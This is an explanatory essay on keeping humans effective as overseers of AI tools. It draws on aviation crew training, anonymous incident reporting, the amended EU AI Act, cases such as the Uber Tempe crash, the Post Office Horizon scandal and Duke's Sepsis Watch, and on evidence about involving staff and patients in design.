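Crews learn to object in steps. A first officer who thinks the fuel is low states the fact, then says she is worried, then proposes an action, and takes the controls if the captain still doesn't respond. Captains learn to invite objections and answer them. Pilots also cross-check each other. When one enters a new altitude in the autopilot, the other reads it from the display and confirms it. One pilot flies while the other monitors, so that a minor problem, such as a failed light bulb, doesn't distract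 the whole crew.

CRM's best-known success came in 1989, when an engine broke up on a United DC-10 over Iowa and the aircraft lost the hydraulic pressure that moved its controls. The captain, Al Haynes, let an off-duty instructor help steer with the engine throttles, and 184 of the 296 people on board survived the crash landing. Haynes credited CRM, but nobody knows how a crew without CRM training would have done.

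Systematic evidence for CRM training is weaker. In 2006, Eduardo Salas and colleagues reviewed 28 published evaluations from aviation and other industries. Trainees generally liked the courses, but the effects on learning and behaviour were mixed, and the reviewers could not establish whether safety improved. Fatal airline accidents are so rare that comparing the accident rates of trained and untrained crews would take a very long time.

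Deaths are common enough in surgery to allow a comparison. In 2010 Julia Neily and colleagues reported on a CRM-style programme in American veterans' hospitals. In 74 hospitals that had trained their surgical teams, annual deaths fell by 18%, from 17 to 14 per 1,000 operations. In 34 hospitals that had not yet trained theirs, deaths fell by 7%, from 15 to 14. Both groups ended at the same level, so regression to the mean may explain part of the difference. But deaths fell further the longer a hospital had been in the programme, which is harder to attribute to chance.

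### When one member of the crew is a machine

Jay Shively and colleagues at NASA proposed in 2018 that CRM should cover automated teammates too. One of their ideas is the working agreement, which divides tasks between people and machines in advance. For example, a triage tool might move patients up the queue by itself but need a nurse's approval to move anyone down. Shively and colleagues argue from analogy and do not report a trial.

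The analogy with flight crews holds best for deference. Crew resource management (CRM) made it normal to question a senior colleague, and a nurse who accepts a doubtful triage score is in a similar position to the flight engineer at Tenerife. The analogy is weaker once someone objects. A captain can reconsider, but most triage tools have no way to take in a remark such as "he looks much worse than his pulse suggests". A tool can also warn a person about their decision, but each warning adds to alarm fatigue.

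Cross-checking works only if the second person makes their own judgment. If two reviewers each miss 20% of a machine's errors, independently of each other, 4% of the errors will get past both. If the second reviewer instead accepts the first one's judgment without checking in half of cases, 12% will. Two nurses who have both seen the tool's rating before they examine the patient are probably closer to the second case.

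Replacing one of the two people with software raises the same difficulty. A 2025 study for EASA examined letting one pilot fly alone during cruise while the other rests. It concluded that, with current cockpits and technology, such flights could not be shown to be as safe as flights with two pilots at the controls. The loss of cross-checking was one of the concerns.

### Checking people again and again

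European airline pilots take a proficiency check in a simulator every six months and make an ordinary flight with an examiner once a year. A pilot who fails has to retrain before flying passengers again. The training changes after accidents. Since 2019, for instance, American airlines have had to train pilots to recover from a full stall, which the crew of Air France 447 did not recognise.

A check can become too predictable. Stephen Casner and colleagues (2013) gave 18 airline pilots three emergencies that they regularly practised. When the emergencies came in the usual way, the pilots responded well and similarly. When the same emergencies came unexpectedly, their responses were less appropriate and varied widely. The pilots had practised responding to failures but had little practice in recognising them. Similarly, a triage nurse might have practised overruling a score she knows is wrong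 but have little practice in noticing that a score is wrong.

Regulators also want pilots to fly by hand in ordinary service. In 2013 the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) reported an increase in manual handling errors and encouraged airlines to promote manual flying when conditions allow. Another experiment by Casner and colleagues (2014) suggests that such practice should include the thinking that automation usually does for pilots. Sixteen airline pilots flew a Boeing 747 simulator with varying amounts of automation. Their manual control skills were mostly intact, even when they rarely practised them, but they had more trouble with tasks such as keeping track of their position without a map display or recognising a failed instrument. A nurse may likewise still take a pulse correctly long after losing practice in ranking the patients in a full waiting room by urgency.

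Other workplaces can adopt similar routines to the airlines' at fairly low cost. The table shows versions for the triage nurse and for an accountant who approves invoices that an AI tool has categorized.

| Airline practice | Triage nurse | Accountant |
|---|---|---|
| Simulator check with failures | Rates fictional patients, some with wrong scores and some with no score | Reviews old invoices, some of them wrongly sorted |
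| Examiner on an ordinary flight | A senior nurse watches an hour of a normal shift | A colleague re-sorts a sample of approved invoices without seeing the tool's categories |
| Flying by hand | Ranks a waiting room without the tool on quiet days | Sorts a batch without the tool |
| Retraining after a failed check | Works beside a colleague until she passes | A colleague countersigns until he passes |

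For 40 nurses, two 45-minute sessions a year would take 60 hours of working time. The planted errors and their timing have to change each session, or staff will learn what to expect. Frequent practice does not help if it teaches the wrong thing, as it did when Patriot crews drilled on approving engagements.

### What pilots want from AI

Pilots' organisations expect these checks to change. *Artificial Intelligence in civil aviation*, the 2025 joint position of the European Cockpit Association (ECA) and the International Federation of Air Line Pilots' Associations (IFALPA), calls for training in critical thinking, making decisions under stress and using intuition. It objects to regulators' efforts to promote "trust" in AI as a kind of branding. It argues that trust should follow from certification and from knowing a system's limits, and that pilots should challenge the system's output where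 necessary.

The pilots' most specific demand is for an interface that presents options, never a single fixed outcome, shows how the AI system selected them and how confident it is, and leaves the pilot to choose and carry out the action. The HAIKU prototype that proposes up to three alternative airports roughly fits this description.

Comparing options takes time that some decisions don't allow. Collision-avoidance equipment, which is conventional automation and not AI, gives each crew one instruction, such as "climb". In 2002 two aircraft collided over southern Germany, killing 71 people, after one crew followed a controller's instruction to descend instead of their equipment's instruction to climb. International rules now make clear that pilots should follow the equipment. The pilots' principle therefore suits choices that take minutes, but works poorly when two crews must coordinate their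 moves within seconds.

ECA and IFALPA also want limits on how flight data is used. Airlines record how crews fly in order to find safety problems, and pilots consent on condition that the recordings stay confidential and are not used to punish anyone. The organisations want the same protection for heart-rate and eye-tracking data, which assistants such as HAIKU's FOCUS prototype depend on. Unions have an interest in preserving their members' authority and shielding them from punishment, but these protections also serve safety, because people who expect punishment hide their mistakes.

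### Reporting mistakes without punishment

In December 1974 a TWA flight approaching Washington's Dulles airport hit a mountain after a misunderstanding between the pilots and air traffic control, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier a United crew had misunderstood air traffic control in the same way and narrowly missed the same mountain. The crew told their company, but no mechanism existed for passing the warning to other airlines (NASA, 2021).

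The FAA and NASA created the Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) in 1976. The FAA pays for it but does not run it, because it recognised that people would be reluctant to confess to the agency that could punish them, according to *NASA seeks input on aviation safety program* by AOPA, an American pilots' association. NASA calls itself an "independent honest-broker" and does not tell the FAA who has reported.

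Pilots, air traffic controllers, cabin crew, dispatchers, mechanics and drone operators can all file reports. NASA's *ASRS Program Briefing* records 106,087 reports in 2023, or 408 per working day. Two analysts read each report within five working days. The analysts are experienced pilots, controllers and mechanics. If a report describes an urgent hazard, they alert whoever can fix it. They combine reports about the same event and may phone a reporter for clarification. Then they remove all identifying details, send the reporter the strip of the form with their name on it as proof of filing, and destroy the original. The anonymous versions of fully analysed reports go into a public database.

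The reporter gets limited protection in return. The FAA may still find that she broke a rule, but it will not fine her or suspend her licence if she did so inadvertently, had no violation in the previous five years, and filed within 10 days. The protection does not cover crimes, accidents or a lack of competence.

NASA can't order changes, but its alerts do lead to them. After an alert about confusing taxiway markings at Los Angeles, the airport committed to enlarging a painted "X" and moving it closer to the runway edge. Another alert concerned a radio beacon near Chicago, where one published chart and the controllers' chart showed aircraft circling in different directions. The FAA set a date for correcting the charts. Pilots and controllers had been working from conflicting displays, an interface fault that neither group could have seen alone.

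From 2014 to 2023 the analysts issued about one alert for every 600 reports, so most reports lead to no immediate fix. The reports are useful mainly as a collection that researchers and investigators can search, but they can't show how common a problem is. Reports fell by 39% in 2020, but the pandemic stopped so many flights that the drop is weak evidence about safety. More seriously for AI tools, people can report only the mistakes they notice. A nurse who accepts a wrong score and never learns what happened to the patient won't know there is a mistake to report.

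### What AI incident records leave out

The closest thing to a public collection of AI incidents is the AI Incident Database, a non-profit project that started in November 2020. *The Mechanisms of AI Harm* (Hoffmann, 2025) reports that the database had indexed more than 1,200 cases of harm or near misses by October 2025, 279 of them since the start of that year. Hoffmann, a researcher at CSET, studied over 200 cases to develop six categories of how harm comes about, then tested the categories on a random sample of 200. One category is "failures of human oversight".

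One such case involved an English test for immigrants to the UK. The testing company used voice-recognition software to detect people who sat the test for others. The software flagged 97% of the recordings over three years. Two staff members had to agree before the company declared a result invalid, and they agreed on more than half of the flagged tests. The government cancelled thousands of visas. Hoffmann suspects automation bias and anchoring, but says it is unclear whether the reviewers were experts or had any training in comparing voices. She also doesn't say what was on their screens.

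Such gaps are hard to avoid because the database relies on journalists. It over-represents incidents that attract attention, as Hoffmann acknowledges, and outsiders usually can't tell which model a system used. A reporter can establish that somebody lost a visa, but seldom that "no match" and "not analysed" looked the same to the user.

Legal duties to report are growing, but they mostly concern severe outcomes. A Californian law in effect since January 2026 covers critical safety incidents at large AI developers, such as losing control of a model. The EU's AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems, meaning the companies that develop or sell them, to report serious incidents, normally within 15 days. According to the law firm Osborne Clarke's marked-up text, *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), an incident is serious if it directly or indirectly leads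 to death or serious harm to health, serious harm to property or the environment, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, or a breach of laws that protect fundamental rights.

| | ASRS | AI Incident Database | EU serious-incident reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main source | People who were involved | Journalists | The provider |
| Near misses | Yes | Only if somebody publicises them | Not required |
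| User and interface | First-hand account, with follow-up calls | Whatever the press coverage mentions | No specific requirement in the definition |
| Reason to report | Protection from penalties | None for the user | Legal duty |

The United crew's narrow escape in 1974 would not count as a serious incident under the European definition, although a warning about it could have saved the TWA flight. The hospital can collect such cases itself. A button beside each score could record the screen as the nurse saw it, with the tool's version and mode, and ask her for a one-sentence report. Someone outside her line of management would read the reports and remove the names. If three nurses in a month mistake the grey box for "low risk", the hospital can change the box without knowing how common the mistake is.

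### The EU AI Act after the 2026 amendment

The AI Act is the most prominent law that now calls for practices like these. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which entered into force on 27 July 2026, amended the Act and postponed much of it.

| Duty | Who has it | When it applies |
|---|---|---|
| Support staff's AI literacy (Article 4) | Providers and deployers of any AI system | Since February 2025, in a weaker form since July 2026 |
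| Design the system for human oversight (Article 14) | Providers of high-risk systems | 2 December 2027 for the uses the Act lists; 2 August 2028 for regulated products |
| Assign competent overseers (Article 26) | Deployers of high-risk systems | The same dates |
| Report serious incidents (Article 73) | Providers of high-risk systems | August 2026 on paper |

A deployer is an organisation that uses a system under its own authority, such as the hospital. The Act lists emergency patient triage among its high-risk uses, so the triage tool generally falls under the earlier date. The reporting duty will probably have little effect before then, because the rules that define high-risk systems don't yet apply.

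The amendment left Articles 14 and 26 unchanged. The European Commission's *Article 14* reproduces the current text, which requires providers to design high-risk systems, including their interfaces, so that people can oversee them effectively. The overseers must be able to understand a system's limits, interpret its output, override it and stop it safely. They must also be able to "remain aware" of automation bias, which the article mentions by name. For systems that identify people remotely by their faces or other physical features, at least two competent people must separately verify a match before anyone acts on it, with exceptions for police and border authorities. The English-test case shows that a second signature may add little if both people trust the machine.

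Article 26 of the EU AI Act requires deployers to assign human oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support, and to monitor the system in use. This comes close to requiring crew resource management (CRM) and recurrent checks, but the article does not set an interval, a test or a pass mark. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) addresses the open problem of how an authority could test whether oversight works.

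Awareness of automation bias is also a weak remedy by itself, since warnings did little to reduce the bias in earlier experiments. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025) argue in *Automation bias in the AI Act* that the Act divides responsibility for the bias unevenly between providers and deployers, and that its focus on providers doesn't adequately address design and context as causes. For example, a provider can explain automation bias in the manual, but only the hospital can give a nurse two minutes per patient instead of one.

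Article 4 used to require providers and deployers to ensure that their staff had a sufficient level of AI literacy. Since July they have only had to take measures to support the development of AI literacy and, according to the European Union, need not guarantee that any individual reaches a particular level. The EU says it relaxed the duty because it burdened smaller companies in particular. The change may do little harm to safety. Hoffmann cites research in which people with low AI literacy relied more on a system, while those with high literacy distrusted it so much that their decisions became less accurate. A general course is a poor substitute for practice with the tool's actual errors, and neither version of Article 4 requires that practice.

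The amendment also exempts systems already on the market before the relevant date from the high-risk rules, unless their design changes significantly afterwards. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 regardless. A private clinic that buys a triage tool in 2026 may therefore never have to meet Article 26 if the tool's design doesn't change significantly, even though its nurses will have used the tool longer than nurses at clinics that buy one later.

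### Who takes the blame

Requiring a named overseer also creates a risk. In a 2019 paper, the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish coined the term "moral crumple zone". Just as the front of a car crumples to absorb the force of a crash, the person in a complex automated system may be the part that "bears the brunt of the moral and legal responsibilities", as quoted in The Straits Times. This protects the technology and its maker at the expense of the person nearest to it, whereas a car's crumple zone protects the driver.

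In 2018, an Uber test car that was driving itself in Tempe, Arizona, struck and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across the road. The safety operator behind the wheel was looking at her phone. Investigators found that Uber had set the car's built-in emergency braking to switch off whenever the computer was driving, and had earlier cut the operators in each car from two to one. They blamed the operator's inattention, but also Uber's poor oversight of its operators and its failure to guard against complacency. Prosecutors did not charge Uber. The operator pleaded guilty to endangerment and received three years' probation.

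Defenders of human oversight can reply that the operator was negligent, since watching the road was her only job. If bad system design excused every overseer, they would have less reason to pay attention. A jury can also divide the blame, as one did when it found Tesla 33% responsible for the Key Largo crash. The AI Act puts its duties on providers and deployers, not on the employee they appoint, so a nurse would not owe a fine under it for missing an error.

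That last reply is only partly reassuring, because the Act doesn't stop her employer from dismissing her or her professional body from disciplining her. Johannes Walter, an economist at the German research institute ZEW, says in IAPP's *EU AI Act shines light on human oversight needs* that too many people see human oversight as a "panacea" that lets them stop worrying about the AI. An organisation with that attitude may appoint an overseer without giving her the means to do the job.

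ECA and IFALPA accept that pilots carry ultimate responsibility, but conclude that as long as people answer for the results of AI-assisted decisions, they should have control, understanding and authority to match. If it is unclear how responsibility is shared with a machine, people may also choose what protects them from blame over what is safest. Hoffmann describes doctors doing this with NarxCare, an American tool that scores patients' risk of opioid misuse. The company says the score should only inform decisions, but many states require doctors to consult the program, and in some the police can see its data without a warrant. Fearing for their licences, doctors have relied heavily on the scores and prescribed less, even to patients in real need.

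Whether an overseer deserves blame depends partly on what other people would have done in her place. The psychologist James Reason called this the substitution test, and recurrent checks provide the evidence for it. If 24 of the hospital's 40 nurses miss a certain kind of wrong score in a drill, a nurse who misses one on the ward has done what most of her colleagues would do, and the hospital should look for the cause in the screen, the staffing or the training. If 38 of them catch it, it is fairer to question her conduct. Either way, investigators need to know what she saw. ECA and IFALPA want a reliable way to reconstruct what a system showed its user at any given time, which a hospital can't do if it saves only the final score.

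## Who takes part in design, and what it does for safety

If a triage tool saves only the final score, its developers probably needed nothing else. An accident investigator would have asked them to save the whole screen, but investigators usually arrive after something has gone wrong. The case for involving several professions in a design, along with the people it affects, has three steps:

1. Hazards arise where software, daily work and the organisation meet, not only inside the software.
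2. Each profession sees some of these hazards and overlooks others.
3. A team drawn from one profession therefore misses hazards that other people would have caught.

In *The AI Two-Step*, Chris Ansell, who directs the Center for Catastrophic Risk Management, argues that people should examine the technology's failures and then ask how it interacts with the organisation around it. He suspects that the word "autonomous" leads people to overlook the organisation.

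### Where the hazard was in Tempe

The Uber test car that killed a pedestrian in Tempe in 2018 had faults in all three places. In *Learning from the Failure of Autonomous and Intelligent Systems*, Macrae (2022) analysed 48 public documents on the crash, including the federal investigation, Uber's safety reviews and press reports. The pedestrian, Elaine Herzberg, was crossing the road outside a marked crossing, and the car hit her at 39 mph.

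| Time | What happened |
|---|---|
| 5.6 seconds before impact | The software detected her, then kept switching between "vehicle", "bicycle" and "other". At each switch it lost the record of her movement. |
| 1.5 seconds before | It classed her as "other", treated her as stationary and adjusted its course slightly. |
| 1.2 seconds before | It classed her as a bicycle and registered an emergency, but a rule delayed any reaction by one second. |
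| 0.2 seconds before | An alarm sounded for the operator. The software could not brake hard once a crash was imminent. |
| 0.7 seconds after | The operator braked. |

The one-second delay prevented harsh braking for false alarms. Uber's developers blocked emergency braking to make sudden stops rarer, and assumed that the operator would step in. But she got no alert when the delay began, and the alarm left her 0.2 seconds, too little time for anyone to react. A human factors specialist would probably have objected to a design that relied on the operator to step in but warned her too late.

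According to press reports that Macrae cites, Uber's managers introduced a target of no more than one "bad experience" per ride, and a few days later the developers removed emergency braking. Uber had no safety plan or dedicated safety manager for its test driving, and it did not require new software to pass a set series of track tests before going onto public roads.

One crash can't show how often hazards arise this way. Investigators who look for organisational causes will usually find some, and companies that have never had a crash may also lack a safety manager. Macrae calls his framework provisional, and much of his evidence on Uber's culture comes from journalists' sources.

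Macrae reports that Volvo's own braking system, which Uber had switched off, would likely have prevented a fatal collision with Herzberg. A hazard with organisational causes can therefore have a purely technical fix, if someone with the authority to make it sees the need.

### Who knows what, from the first idea to monitoring

The table uses the triage tool to show how knowledge is spread over a system's life. The entries are illustrations.

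| Stage | Who knows what |
|---|---|
| Choosing the problem | Nurses know where patients wait too long. Managers know whether anyone is free to act on an alert. Patients know why they gave up and went home. |
| Data | Developers know how the model handles a missing value. Nurses know that a missing temperature often means nobody had time to take it. Lawyers know which records the hospital may use. |
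| Interface | Human factors specialists know what people misread under pressure. Nurses know what they look at first. |
| Trial | Safety engineers know which failures to plant. Developers know which cases the model handles badly. Nurses can tell when a fictional patient is implausible. |
| Release | Managers know which shifts are short of staff. Lawyers know who answers for a wrong rating. Patients know whether anyone told them about the tool. |
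| Monitoring | Developers can see the model's scores drift. Nurses know which steps their colleagues skip. Patients who went home and got worse know that a rating was wrong. |

People affected by a system rarely describe a problem in its developers' terms. At a 2024 workshop, recorded in the National Academies' *Human and Organizational Factors in AI Risk Management* (2025), Erie Meyer of the US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau explained how her agency had studied banks' chatbots. It searched the public's complaints for the word "human", because many customers had written that they couldn't reach one and had not mentioned a chatbot.

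### The mixed team on the runway assistant

*A Human Centric Design Approach for Future Human-AI Teaming in Aviation* (Kirwan, Venditti and colleagues, 2024) describes the review team in HAIKU, the European project that tested the runway assistant ISA. A human factors specialist leads the team, which includes the design owner, at least one user who has tried the prototype, and at least one of the AI's developers. They answer the project's long list of questions together, then go through scenarios that test procedures, equipment, surroundings and people.

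In one scenario, a flying school sends up aircraft without notice. The aircraft appear on the radar, but ISA leaves them out of its order because they have no electronic strips, so the controller has to create the strips by hand and fit the aircraft in. The team concluded that ISA should place such aircraft in the order itself. In another scenario, ISA changes the order while one controller is handing over to the next. The team wanted the handover checklist to include a short briefing on ISA, since the incoming controller has to understand the order immediately.

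The team was sometimes lenient in its answers. It recorded that ISA's alert was "pretty clear", but noted on the same list that some participants in the first trial had missed the arrows that mark a change of order.

A controller seems more likely than a programmer to think of the flying school, but Kirwan and colleagues do not say who raised which point, so their examples fit the idea that professions see different hazards but do not prove it. No one gave the same prototype to a team of developers alone and counted what it found. Such a test would not take long, because each analysis typically took one to five days plus preparation.

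In September 2026 EASA gave aviation authorities similar advice about their own staff, suggesting that they consider a cross-disciplinary group with expertise in safety, operations, certification, data, cybersecurity, law and human factors. Pilots could qualify under operations, but the list includes no one to represent passengers.

### When the extra knowledge changes nothing

A mixed team can find more hazards than a team from one profession, as in this invented example. Suppose a triage tool has 20 hazards: eight in the software, six in the nurses' work and six in the way the hospital is run. Each specialist spots 75% of the hazards in her own field and 15% of the rest, independently of her colleagues. On average, three engineers would together find about 12.5 of the 20, while an engineer, a nurse and a manager would find about 16.4.

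If the engineer fixes every hazard she finds herself but acts on only half of those the other two find without her, the mixed team removes about 12.1 hazards. That is slightly fewer than the three engineers remove, so the gain from including other professions disappears.

Uber trained its operators to look out for pedestrians crossing away from marked crossings, and operators regularly reported meeting them, but the software was not built to assume that such a pedestrian was trying to cross the road. Operators and other staff could not halt testing if they thought the cars unsafe, although other developers reportedly treated that power as standard. Reviews of serious near misses, including one in which a car drove on the pavement, reportedly took several days to begin. Adding people from another profession to the team would have done little unless their warnings could lead to a car being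 stopped.

### The Post Office and the people who used its software

Some users of the UK Post Office's Horizon accounting system knew that something was wrong. The Post Office introduced the non-AI system, supplied by Fujitsu, from 1999 in branches run by self-employed sub-postmasters. When Horizon showed a shortfall in a branch, the Post Office demanded that the sub-postmaster make it up. Many who phoned the helpline later testified that staff had told them nobody else had the problem.

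Kahn and colleagues quote a researcher who blames the Post Office Horizon scandal on "the gross failure of management" rather than the technology. In 2019 the High Court found that faults in Horizon could cause false shortfalls, and had done so. In 2024 Parliament passed a law overturning hundreds of convictions.

An individual sub-postmaster would have struggled to prove her case. Suppose that in one year 10 sub-postmasters out of 10,000 steal, and the software wrongly reports shortfalls in 20 other branches. Two thirds of the reported shortfalls are false, but a prosecutor who thinks the software is always right would conclude that all 30 sub-postmasters are thieves. Each innocent sub-postmaster sees one unexplained shortfall and may suspect herself. Only the organisation that receives all the complaints can notice that 20 of them are similar.

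Better consultation while Fujitsu was designing Horizon might not have found the faults, since software often fails in ways nobody predicted. The sub-postmasters needed somebody to take their reports seriously once the system was in use. They were dealing with what organisation studies calls a coercive bureaucracy, which uses technology in ways that limit what employees contribute and leaves repairs to specialists. Ansell's essay contrasts this with an enabling bureaucracy, which lets employees see how the technology works and step in.

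### Sepsis Watch at Duke

Staff at Duke University Hospital in North Carolina had far more influence over Sepsis Watch, a system that estimates sepsis risk every hour for adults in the emergency department. *Real-World Integration of a Sepsis Deep Learning Technology Into Routine Clinical Care* (Sendak, 2020) describes the work from clinicians' first proposal in October 2015 to the launch in November 2018.

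The clinicians influenced which problem the system would address. An earlier alert system had caused alarm fatigue without improving patients' results. The clinicians also found that patients often got individual parts of the recommended treatment, but staff did not complete the follow-up steps due within three and six hours. The hospital therefore needed to track treatment as well as make predictions.

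The clinicians' most important decision was probably who would receive the alerts. They expected emergency staff to be too tired of alerts, so they chose the rapid response nurses, who already looked after deteriorating patients around the hospital. One of these nurses checks the list on a tablet and phones the emergency doctor about every patient who has sepsis or is at high risk of it. No patient goes onto the treatment list until the doctor has independently reviewed and confirmed the case.

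The team agreed that one nurse could handle up to four high-risk alerts an hour. On an average day, about 14 patients met the criteria for sepsis and seven more were at high risk. Clinical leaders cared more about the share of alerts that were correct than about explanations, because sepsis is treated in much the same way whatever its cause. Without their input, engineers might have spent months on explanations.

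The nurses' comments turned a display of risk scores into a tool for managing the work. The first version let a nurse hide a patient for 12 hours, but the second removed this function so that every patient stayed visible. For three months before the launch, the system ran on live data without alerting staff. Clinical leaders reviewed 50 high-risk cases, each after a 72-hour delay, to check the threshold.

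Emergency doctors and rapid response nurses had hardly worked together before. In the last four weeks, the team spent nearly a dozen hours a week building contacts between them. The first person to use the system on duty was a nurse who had helped design it.

The hospital kept making changes after the launch. Rapid response nurses had been phoning the charge nurse, who was supposed to pass messages on, but the team found that they needed to call the patient's bedside nurse. A committee of nurses, doctors and administrators approved such changes and received weekly figures.

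Staff nevertheless took part on terms that the project's leaders set. To respect doctors' authority, the team called Sepsis Watch a tool to support doctors and nurses and never used the term "artificial intelligence" in presentations or messages. *Integrating a Machine Learning System Into Clinical Workflows* describes the designers of the working routine as clinicians, administrators and data scientists, so patients apparently had no part in designing it.

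Elish and Watkins found in *Repairing Innovation* that rapid response nurses did most of the work of fitting Sepsis Watch into the hospital, such as smoothing relations between professions, and that this work was often hidden and undervalued. Data & Society's *Disruption and Repair* describes how the system disrupted power relations and the flow of information, and how nurses repaired them. Involving nurses helped the system work, but it also gave them an extra job.

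### Did patients at Duke do better?

The Duke Institute for Health Innovation, which developed the system, says that Duke's compliance with the three-hour treatment steps, as reported to the US government, has doubled since the launch. Sendak puts the rate before the launch at 51% for three of those steps combined (antibiotics, a lactate test and a blood culture). A rate of 51% can't double, so the two figures must measure compliance differently, and the claim is hard to judge without knowing how.

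Compliance also matters only as a means to better patient outcomes. Duke University's clinical trial registration, *Implementation and Evaluations of Sepsis Watch*, lists 32,003 patients and no comparison group. Sendak had planned to compare death rates and lengths of stay before and after the launch, but Duke does not appear to have published the results. Even a clear improvement would have several possible causes, since a nurse who phones doctors about sepsis every day might raise compliance without any model.

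In 2025 Valan, Prakash and colleagues tested the model in the emergency departments of another health system, Summa Health (*Evaluating sepsis watch generalizability through multisite external validation*). They studied how well the model works elsewhere, not what the staff's involvement contributed.

### Evidence from comparisons

These four cases show that participation can change a design and that ignoring people can be disastrous. None of them compares a system that many people helped to design with a similar one designed without their help, so they do not show how much harm participation prevents.

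Researchers have run controlled trials of worker participation in design in physical workplaces. In 2008 Eija Haukka and colleagues reported a trial with 504 workers in 119 Finnish kitchens. In randomly chosen kitchens, the workers identified strenuous tasks, proposed improvements and made several hundred changes. Afterwards they had no less muscle and joint pain than workers in the other kitchens. However, a review by Irina Rivilis and colleagues from the same year found partial to moderate evidence that such programmes reduced symptoms, injuries and lost working days.

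Lifting pans differs from overseeing a model, and kitchen workers may have had little control over the causes of their pain, such as the number of meals. But the trial is a reason not to count changes to a design as proof of safety. Kirwan and colleagues cite such changes as evidence that HAIKU's reviews were worthwhile. A hospital group could run a better test with a tool it already planned to introduce. It could choose half its sites at random for design sessions with nurses and patients, then plant the same wrong scores at every site and count how many the staff catch.

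### Objections and replies

Critics often say that organisations consult people without giving them power. The American planner Sherry Arnstein made this point in 1969 in her "ladder of citizen participation", which ranks informing and consulting people as tokenism because those in charge can ignore what they hear. At the National Academies workshop, Nathanael Fast noted that power strongly influences whose feedback organisations consider. Alex Givens of the Center for Democracy & Technology proposed publishing both what communities said and what changed as a result. This would make ignoring people more embarrassing, but organisations could still do it.

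The time required is a stronger objection for small organisations. Sendak estimates that Sepsis Watch took about 8,000 hours of staff time, roughly four or five years of work for one person, without counting students and trainees. A small clinic can't spare that much time. However, the figure covers the whole project, including the software, and HAIKU's reviews took days. A clinic that buys a finished tool can ask three nurses and three patients to try it for an afternoon.

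Delaying deployment can lead to preventable deaths. The Duke institute estimated before the launch that its model had the potential to save eight lives a month. If that was right, using the model during the three silent months alone could have saved 24 lives. But the estimate assumes that staff would have acted on the alerts, and the hospital's previous system had shown that they might not. Tamara Kneese argued at the workshop that slower deployment leaves time to consider feedback before a system causes harm. Whether delay is justified depends on how much good the system would do immediately and how hard it would be to undo its mistakes.

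Participants may also be unrepresentative. Duke's weekly meetings before the launch included one or two leaders from each staff group, and the clinicians who had worked on the design then promoted the system to their colleagues. People who volunteer for two years of meetings are probably more enthusiastic about a system than those who have to use it on night shifts. Workshop participants warned that organisations exhaust the same few community experts, and called for fair pay and lasting relationships.

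How much it matters that participants are representative depends on their task. A single controller can identify a hazard such as the flying school, however unusual she is, because others can check whether the hazard is real. A group that decides how many false alarms are acceptable needs to resemble the people the decision will affect.

Participants can disagree even when all of them are well informed. Lowering the triage tool's threshold from 70 to 50 caught three more deteriorating patients a day and added 25 false alarms. Patients might well prefer 50 and nurses 70. A meeting can reveal the conflict, but someone still has to settle it, and letting whoever complains loudest decide does not make the hospital safer.

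Users can also prefer designs that serve them less well. In the meal experiment, the people who gained most from being made to think disliked it. Users are an excellent source on how the work is done, but designers should test their preferences like any other proposal.

### A hearing, a vote or a veto

Participation in design gives people different amounts of power. In most cases, they give their views and others decide, as with the two-minute staff survey on the tablets at Duke.

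Participants less often get a vote in a system's decisions. In 2019 Min Kyung Lee and colleagues described a system for a Pittsburgh charity that passes on surplus food. Donors, volunteers, recipients and the charity's staff each helped build models of how they would choose who gets a donation. For each donation, the system combined the models' choices by vote, giving the staff's the most weight. The researchers reported a fairer distribution in a test on past donations.

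German employers need the agreement of the works council, which employees elect, before they introduce technology that can monitor staff's behaviour or performance. The council can veto such a system, but if the two sides can't agree, a conciliation board decides.

| Form | Power | Example | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hearing | Others must listen, at most | Survey at Duke | Easy to ignore |
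| Vote | A counted share of the decision | Pittsburgh food charity | A majority can outvote the people most at risk |
| Veto | Can stop a system or one use of it | German works councils; the doctor's confirmation at Duke | Can block good designs |

The more groups can veto a design, the more likely a good design is to be rejected. If six groups each wrongly reject a good design 10% of the time, independently of each other, only 53% of good designs survive. A company can limit the damage by letting staff pause a test, which Uber did not do, and requiring a quick review before the pause becomes permanent. A false alarm then stops driving for a few hours.

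### Appeals by the people affected

People affected by a decision may have no say until it goes against them. At the National Academies workshop, Marc Rotenberg of the Center for AI and Digital Policy argued for banning consequential AI decisions about people unless someone can fully explain the reasoning and the person affected can meaningfully contest the decision.

European data protection law gives people the right to contest significant decisions that a machine makes alone and to have a person review them. A patient may therefore lose these rights if a nurse is involved, even if she approves every score the system produces. The EU's highest court narrowed this gap in 2023 by ruling that a credit score can itself count as the decision if a lender relies heavily on it. The EU AI Act adds a right to an explanation of the role that certain high-risk systems played in a decision, even if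 a person made the final choice.

A right to appeal corrects only part of the harm. Suppose a system wrongly refuses benefits to 1,000 people. If 60% of them learn enough to suspect a mistake, a quarter of those appeal, and reviewers overturn half of the appealed refusals, 75 people get their money. If the reviewers see only the original score and overturn one in ten, 15 people do. A manager would be wrong to treat the 850 people who did not appeal as proof that the system works, because they were wrongly refused too.

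The reviewer needs information that the system did not use, such as a bank statement or the applicant's own account, and the authority to act on it. Appeals also have to reach the people who can repair the system. If 40 of the 150 appeals mention the same missing payslip, the fault is probably in the data, and correcting it would also help people who did not appeal.
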